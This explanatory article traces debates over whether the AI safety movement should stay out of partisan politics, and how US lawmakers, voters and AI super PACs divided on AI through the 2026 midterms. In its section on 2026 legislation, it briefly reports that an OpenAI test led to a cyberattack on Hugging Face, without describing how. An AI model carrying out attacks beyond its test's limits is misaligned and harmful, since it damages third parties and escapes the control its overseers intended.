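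*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* focuses more on what people in the movement say about other subjects. It gives the example of an astronomer who finds an asteroid with a 50% chance of hitting the Earth, then spends her spare time posting about zoning reform. Her opinions on zoning may be right, but they make people doubt that she believes in the asteroid. The essay separates politics that the mission requires, such as rules on computing power, licences and treaties, from "hobby politics", such as opinions on immigration or the Middle East. It argues that AI safety organisations should take no position on hobby politics and endorse no candidates, except perhaps over AI safety itself. It also argues that people in more public roles should keep their other causes more private, and that the movement should cultivate champions on both the left and the right.

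One reader raised the example of Richard Stallman, the free-software campaigner, who posts about dozens of causes without making anyone doubt that he cares about the climate. The answer was that every unrelated opinion still drives away some people who would otherwise listen. This seems plausible, though the essay does not measure how many. Another reader objected that many people in AI safety think the other causes have the same root, such as humanity's failure to coordinate, and so would not accept that they are hobbies. Some policies are also hard to classify, since limits on selling chips to China are both AI policy and foreign policy. By the essay's own account, fossil fuel companies spent decades and billions of dollars presenting climate change as a left-wing cause, and staying silent about zoning would not protect AI safety from a similar campaign.

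### Can a movement that wants laws avoid politics?

Some critics think trying to stay out of politics is confused. In *Making AI Political* (2025), the AI researcher Julian Togelius sympathises with technologists who want to keep politics away from their work, but argues that a democracy has to decide what to do about AI, including who should control the most powerful models, and that politics means discussing laws together. Yudkowsky himself called for strict and globally enforced limits on AI development in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (April 2026).

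Kuperman replied to Yudkowsky the same month in *Only Politics Can Prevent Extinction*, arguing that politicians will not pass such laws unless voters threaten their seats. He points out that most Americans have supported legal marijuana since 2013, but it remained illegal under federal law. More Americans have opposed than supported the embargo on Cuba since 1999, but it was also still in force. AI regulation also faces a rich industry that is already spending heavily on elections. Marijuana is an awkward example for Kuperman, because campaigners have organised for decades and still have not won legalisation in Congress.

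Kuperman wants the billionaire Dustin Moskovitz to run for president. One reader answered that a small chance of persuading whoever wins may be worth more than a tiny chance of electing an ideal candidate. Kuperman replied that advocates can do both, and that politicians will ignore persuasion until they see that voters care.

This objection is a good reason to reject the advice to avoid political topics, at least for anyone who wants regulation. It is a much weaker argument against the advice to keep AI safety from becoming one party's issue. *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* agrees that "AI safety is politics", and a movement can threaten politicians in both parties with the loss of votes.

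### Did the slogan make people naive about power?

Andrew Critch argued in *Power dynamics as a blind spot or blurry spot* (2021) that people around LessWrong had neglected a future in which many AI systems serve many competing owners. Some of this neglect was deliberate, because early writers on AI risk, sometimes including Critch, feared that asking whose values AI would serve would provoke companies and states into fighting over it. That competition had begun anyway by 2021, so avoiding the question could no longer prevent it.

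Critch thought the slogan had probably contributed. He found 32 well-rated LessWrong posts that linked to Yudkowsky's essay. He argued that, whatever Yudkowsky intended, a reader who is afraid of reasoning badly about politics may avoid the subject and never get better at it. He also knew at least five people in the community who found it hard to think about topics on which they disagreed with friends or colleagues.

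Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, answered that Critch was combining two activities. Christiano thought the community spent a lot of time on how conflict could harm everyone and much less on trying to shift power from one group to another. The slogan mostly discourages the second activity. He guessed that 10–20% of the community's work dealt with several interacting AI systems, compared with under 2% of the papers at NeurIPS 2020, a leading AI conference. Critch replied that the community should be compared with the people best at gaining and using power, since they will shape the future. He also suspected that people who dislike power struggles end up avoiding even thinking about them. Neither had evidence that could isolate the slogan's effect, and a count of links can't isolate it either.

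*Politics is an EA blindspot* makes a similar complaint about effective altruism, and also blames the slogan more than the essay. It argues that when prominent people say nothing about politics in public, newcomers conclude that it doesn't matter, and hardly anyone funds research on it. Its main example is the Trump administration's 2025 cuts to foreign aid, which surprised most of the community even though they were possibly the decade's most important event in global health.

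Some readers doubted that anyone could have prevented the cuts. Another reader had estimated before the 2024 election that a Kamala Harris victory would mean about $16 billion more in aid over four years, and thought charities could at least have prepared for her defeat. But the movement had already been involved in politics, since its leading funder was among the ten largest donors in that election cycle. *Politics is an EA blindspot* still recommends that most of the community stay nonpartisan. It asks a few people to analyse politics openly and everyone else to admit that their silence has drawbacks.

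### The cost of courting the right

In the discussion under *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause*, one reader argued that keeping its distance from the left had already badly hurt the movement. In this reader's view, people who worried about AI but didn't share the left's suspicion of profit went to work for the leading AI companies, which then raced each other and worked with the US government. If these people had been part of the left, they might have opposed those companies from outside.

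Another participant answered that many people on the left think AI is a scam that doesn't work, and so reject the movement's central belief. The reader named left-wing writers who do mention extinction, though a third participant thought they were only being rhetorical. Senator Bernie Sanders is a clearer exception. Republicans such as Josh Hawley and Ron DeSantis have also voiced serious concern about AI, and their party will hold the presidency until after the 2028 election. If dangerous AI arrives before then, the movement will need the support of some Republicans, whatever it thinks of their other policies.

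This is a good reason to talk to Republicans, but it does not justify insulting Democrats. AE Studio's post called Harris's remarks about AI risk "DEI-flavored", a jab at diversity programmes, and accused the left of confusing extinction with bias. Yudkowsky's original essay asked writers to resist such digs. *The current AI strategic landscape* suggests ways to interest right-wingers in AI safety, but it also says people should campaign honestly for what they believe, and its author refuses to pose as a conservative.

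### Can anyone do more than delay a split?

Some people think AI safety will become partisan whatever its advocates do. Once voters care about a subject, candidates have reasons to take opposite sides on it, and American primaries reward those who please their own party's supporters. If they are right, the sensible plan is to delay this and try to pass as much legislation as possible before AI becomes a major election issue, because Congress sometimes passes bipartisan laws on subjects that get little attention.

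Leicht also doubts that more public attention will help. Many people in AI policy expect AI to eventually become as big a political issue as abortion or the cost of living, but Leicht predicts in the subtitle of *Seductive Salience* that "AI politics will be about politics, not AI". In another essay, he tells the field not to build an AI safety movement because it wouldn't be able to control it.

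Others want such a movement. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) argues that experts raised the alarm before building a coalition that could turn ordinary people's fear and anger into political action. *A political movement will save us from extinction* (2026) proposes a populist coalition across party lines, whose members would have to accept allies who make them uncomfortable. These plans need the public attention that the plan to delay depends on avoiding. The choice depends partly on which policy one wants to pass. A reporting requirement could become law with little public attention, but the global limits that Yudkowsky wants could not.

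### Did polarisation stall climate policy?

Some critics doubt that partisanship did as much harm to climate policy as the warning assumes. Climate change is less of a party issue in many other countries, and these critics think practical obstacles have held back progress more than polarisation has. Some also argue that the problem turned out to be easier to solve than people feared, without much government intervention. One answer is that AI safety may need more intervention. If safe systems cost much more to build than unsafe ones, companies will not choose them without government pressure, and a divided Congress will matter more than it did for the climate.

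A cause can also gain from having a party. A party that wins a majority can pass major laws, and even when it is out of power, its supporters can fund private work. *A review of Why Did Environmentalism Become Partisan* suggests that without Gore, neither party might have supported serious action on climate change, and Gore came very close to winning the presidency in 2000. Kuperman's last example shows how both parties can neglect an issue. Asbestos never became partisan, and many Americans believed the government had already banned it, but regulators did not ban chrysotile, a form known to cause cancer, until 2024.

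## Has AI safety become a party issue in the United States?

By early December 2026, American voters had not divided by party over AI safety, but members of Congress had begun to. How far they had divided depends on whether one measures fear of an AI catastrophe, general dislike of AI, or support for regulation, which do not always go together. A senator who expects AI to surpass humans may want the United States to build it faster, before China does. Another may want strict rules because data centres raise electricity bills, without ever having thought about extinction.

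### What members of Congress say

In January 2026 a LessWrong user published a survey of what every member of Congress had said publicly about AI. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model with access to web search, collected the statements. Another model, GPT-4o, scored each member on how seriously they took AGI (AI with general human-level ability), how much they worried about existential risk, and how far competition with China drove their views. The user plotted the scores against a measure of how liberal or conservative each member was, leaving out 151 members for whom Claude had found nothing substantial.

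Only about 20 members of Congress seemed to take AGI seriously. The published list has ten Democrats, ten Republicans and the independent Bernie Sanders. The scores for existential risk also looked mostly like noise, though Democrats had most of the highest ones. The user found this troubling and cited Yudkowsky's slogan, "Politics is the Mind-Killer".

The parties differ more clearly in the list itself. By the survey's own labels, nine of the ten Democrats were at least somewhat concerned about safety, compared with at most four of the ten Republicans. The other six Republicans talked mainly about winning a race, usually against China. The scoring may have widened this gap. GPT-4o had instructions to give the highest scores to people who saw AI as a risk to all of humanity and not just to the United States, so a Republican who feared what China might do with AI would score low.

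Anusha Mathur of NOTUS, a Washington news site, found a much sharper division in mid-2026. Mathur read the statements and proposed bills of 256 members and sorted the members by hand as critical of AI, positive about it, or mixed. Among Republicans, nearly 70% were positive and fewer than 15% were critical. Among Democrats, nearly 60% were critical and fewer than 15% were positive.

Mathur emailed every member to check these labels. Ten agreed to interviews and 38 more sent statements. Anxious Democratic press officers also objected that "critical" was too simple, and Mathur moved a dozen Democrats out of that group. One was Dave Min of California, who had warned of "a revolution on our hands" if politicians did not prepare for AI. His new statement praised AI's "tremendous innovation" before listing its dangers. The only Republican office that asked for a change wanted its member moved from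 mixed to very positive.

The survey included 134 Democrats, so a dozen is about nine percentage points. Without the changes, the Democrats would have looked almost as united against AI as the Republicans were for it, so the result depends heavily on where one draws the line. That so many Democrats disliked the label also suggests that they did not yet see opposing AI as part of being a Democrat. Mathur's interviews suggested some reasons, including campaign donations from the industry and a fear of falling behind China.

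The two surveys can both be right because they measured different things. Mathur usually counted members as critical if they had sponsored a bill to add safeguards or had expressed scepticism about AI on any grounds, including privacy. Members who wanted to deregulate so that companies could build faster usually counted as positive. Members could get either label without expressing an opinion about AGI. A Republican who believes that human-level AI is close and wants America to build it first would count as aware of AGI in the January survey and as positive in Mathur's.

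Both surveys are subjective. One relied on a language model's scores, which the user only spot-checked, and the other on one journalist's reading. Both left out members who had said little about AI. Members who speak up about AI probably have stronger views than those who don't, so Congress as a whole may be less divided than Mathur's percentages suggest.

Newsweek's AI Policy Scorecard supports this to some extent. *Newsweek Maps Congress on AI as Putin Aide Warns on Trade* (2026), a press summary, says the scorecard covers all 537 members and rates them from 1 for an AI sceptic to 5 for a booster. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports that the party averages were close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security. The parties clearly differed only on data centres, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. "Close" is a loose description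 for national security, where the averages were 4.4 and 3.9. The finding on regulation is still hard to reconcile with Mathur's conclusion that Democrats generally want more safeguards while Republicans mostly prefer a hands-off approach. Members with no strong views may have pulled both of Newsweek's averages towards the middle.

Concern about catastrophe has probably spread since January. *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?* (Amram, 2026) counts 42 senators and 120 representatives in the incoming Congress whose statements took catastrophic risk seriously. Claude graded the statements, and Amram checked the grades for nearly all the senators but fewer of the representatives. The January list had about 20 members, but it included only those who took AGI seriously, which Amram's did not require, so the difference between the totals is not a fair measure of the change. Democrats will have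 more than 42 senators, so the totals do not show that the concern is bipartisan.

### What Congress has done

Votes in Congress look much less partisan than the surveys. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 against a proposal from House Republicans to block most state and local AI laws for ten years. The Take It Down Act, which bans publishing intimate images without consent, including those made with AI, passed the House 409–2.

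Neither vote was about catastrophic risk. A senator could oppose all federal AI rules and still want to let states make their own, and the Take It Down Act deals with a harm that almost nobody defends. The 99–1 vote does show that Republican senators were willing to reject something the AI industry wanted. But in December 2025 Trump issued an executive order that drastically limited the states' power to regulate AI, as AllSides' *When AI Turns Politics Upside Down* (2025) describes.

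The bills of 2026 are better evidence, because some of them dealt with the loss of human control. Two events drew attention to the danger. In July an OpenAI test led to a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic, warning that the race to build self-improving models might lead to human extinction. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) describes the response in Congress. The Democrat Amy Klobuchar began negotiating a safety bill with the Republicans Ted Cruz, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, and John Thune, the majority leader. Sanders invited members of both parties to a closed briefing on AI's dangers. The Republican Josh Hawley wrote to OpenAI with 16 questions about the attack and called the company's conduct "reckless".

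Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal also pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill. In *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, Solender (2026) presented this as an unusual case of agreement. But by 29 September the talks between Klobuchar and Cruz had stalled, as both senators told Everett and Gold (2026) in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. Cruz said the parties did not yet agree on the bill and that no committee could take it up before the election.

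Trump's opposition to regulation was one obstacle to consensus, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). In 2024 a House task force of twelve Republicans and twelve Democrats had backed 85 recommendations on AI, but Seth Magaziner, a Democratic representative, told NOTUS that Trump's hands-off approach early in his term had "really set things back in Congress". Trump did not consistently oppose oversight, though. He issued an order in 2026 that added some supervision of AI companies, and his administration drew up a voluntary security framework for advanced models.

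The talks failed, but they probably would not have begun if AI safety were already one party's issue. Leading Republicans tried to write a safety law with a Democrat two months before an election, when the parties usually have the least reason to cooperate. The remaining disagreement is more about how strict the law should be than about whether the danger is real. Even critics of AI differ widely. Sanders wants to ban the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans), while most of the Democrats Mathur interviewed said they wanted to protect consumers without throttling the industry.

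### What voters think

A poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, published on 8 October 2026, found that 64% of American adults thought the pace of AI development was "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that the concern about speed was bipartisan. Few people thought either party had an advantage in handling AI. About eight in ten adults said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control, while fewer than half said this about competing with China, which Republicans in Congress often put first.

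Other polls from the same months had similar results. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from September 2026, found that Americans wanted to slow the development of AI but not stop it. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports an October poll by the firm Bryson Gillette, in which more than half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. A person can want ordinary AI to develop more slowly and still not want anyone to build superintelligence. But the polls suggest that a general pause on AI, which Sanders favours, would go further than most voters want.

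Agreement in a poll can be shallow. Respondents said that human control is very important, but they were not asked whether they would accept slower growth or a Chinese lead in exchange. These polls also can't show what would happen if the parties took clearly opposite sides. To find out, researchers could tell a randomly chosen half of their respondents where party leaders stand on an AI law and compare their answers with the other half's. If Republicans supported the law less when told that Democrats had proposed it, the agreement in the October poll would be fragile.

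Trump's statements are a rough substitute for such an experiment. He has opposed slowing down AI because he fears it would give China an advantage. Yet concern about the pace of AI remained bipartisan, and 67% of adults disapproved of how he was handling the issue. This is weak evidence, because many people may not know his position, and most of those who disapproved are probably Democrats and independents.

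Data centres are a better case because Trump took a side publicly and voters then had to decide. In August he wrote that communities should reject data centres only if they wanted to be "backwards and poor". On 3 November voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. A Gallup poll in May had found that seven in ten Americans opposed building one in their own community, and Mathur notes that this opposition includes most voters in both parties. Voters in the two parties therefore largely agree on the one subject that clearly divides Republicans from Democrats in Newsweek's scorecard. People may find it easier to disagree with their party about something that affects their electricity bills than about a distant danger they have to take on trust.

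### Campaign money and the midterms

The AI industry paid for both sides of the argument. Leading the Future, a network of political action committees, wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also among its largest donors. A rival network, Public First, has significant backing from Anthropic and wants stronger safeguards. Each network runs one committee for Republicans and one for Democrats. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that AI committees spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats.

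The biggest fight between Leading the Future and Public First took place within the Democratic Party. Alex Bores, who had co-written New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, sought the Democratic nomination in the state's 12th congressional district. Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost in June to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future defeated its target, but the nomination did not go to an opponent of regulation. Bores said afterwards that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

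Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026. Chow (2026) says in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that opposition to data centres helped shape key races. In South Carolina, Leading the Future's committees spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican senator Darline Graham. The Democrat Annie Andrews called her "Data Center Darline" and beat her. Democratic campaigns and allied groups spent $140 million on advertising against data centres.

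Newsweek went further and argued that the strongest supporters of AI were the incumbents most likely to lose. By its count on 4 November, 13 of the 15 defeated House Republicans and two of the five defeated Republican senators were rated as AI boosters. That is 15 of 20, but Mathur had found nearly 70% of Republicans positive about AI, so about 14 supporters would be expected among any 20 Republicans. The comparison is rough because the two ratings use different standards, but it gives little reason to think that voters singled out supporters of AI.

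The results for the committees also suggest that party mattered more than AI policy. Most of the Republicans whom either network supported in close races lost, including those funded by Public First, which wanted stronger safeguards. If voters had been punishing candidates for opposing regulation, Public First's Republicans should have done better. The campaign was also about Trump, corruption and the cost of living. Andrews's advertisements portrayed Graham as Trump's puppet, more interested in promoting a data centre than in lowering living costs.

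The sides backed by crypto and AI committees lost nine of the first twelve competitive races to produce a result (White 2026, *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*). But crypto companies supplied about $170 million of the committees' money (White 2026, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*), and AI committees mostly avoided competitive races. A week before the election, only 5% of the AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races (Sledge 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). The midterms therefore barely tested whether voters would choose a candidate because of catastrophic risk, although they did show that candidates could gain by attacking data centres.

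### After the election

Democrats have since begun to talk much more about losing control of AI. On 24 November the news site Axios reported that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic increasingly feared that their most powerful models could not be released safely. The next day, Mills (2026) collected demands for action from three Democratic senators and Sanders in *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter*. Mark Kelly wanted safeguards and independent examiners inside the companies, while Sanders wanted Congress to pause advanced AI development. Brian Schatz called it "absolutely indefensible" to put the subject off until next year. By 4 December the Associated Press described this as a concern of the party in the headline of *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

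An article about Democrats' reactions cannot show that Republicans had none. But a party split could start this way, with one party's leaders taking up the danger as their issue while a president from the other party opposes slowing down AI. Mills reports that the issue is gaining ground among Democratic leaders before the 2028 presidential election. Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland and a possible candidate, has set out a plan for regulating AI. Chris Van Hollen, who is challenging Chuck Schumer to lead the Democrats in the Senate, has said that the most advanced models endanger all of humanity.

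Before the election, House Democrats planned to create a select committee on AI with subpoena power, and they will now have the majority to do it. Passing a law would be harder, because a bill would need 60 votes in the Senate and Trump could veto it. Amram thinks Congress could still act in 2027, partly because Trump is unpopular and cannot run again, which may free more Republicans to disagree with him. Trump has also changed his mind on other policies, and Amram thinks enough public support might persuade him to change it on AI.
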